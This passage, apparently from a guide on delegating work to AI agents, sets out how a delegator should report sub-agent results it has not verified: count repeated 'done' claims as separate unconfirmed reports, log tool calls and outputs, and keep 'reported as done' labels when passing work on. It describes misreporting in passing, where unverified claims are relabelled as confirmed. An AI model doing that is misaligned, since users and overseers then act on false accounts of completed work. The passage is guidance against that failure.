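| How to find out | Ask the supplier whether the money has arrived |

If the delegator asked for the update twice and got "done" both times, it should describe two unconfirmed reports, because the second does not confirm the first. If it gives a probability, it should also give the basis, such as "eight of the last ten reports like this were true". A general warning like "Some results may be inaccurate" is not enough, because the user can't tell from it which result to doubt or what to do about it.

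The report should also point the user to the evidence for its claims. Feng and Liu recommend recording the time of each exchange, the exact model version, the instructions, every tool call with its inputs and outputs, the agent's reply, and any files it changed. They note that existing session logs rarely include all of this. A full record lets the user trace a claim to the system or agent it came from, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

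A long job may produce dozens of unverified results, and giving them all equal weight in a report would make the important ones hard to find. The delegator should start with those that support an irreversible step or a main conclusion. If it passes the work to another agent, it should keep labels such as "reported as done" attached to the results themselves, so that the next agent doesn't report them as "done".
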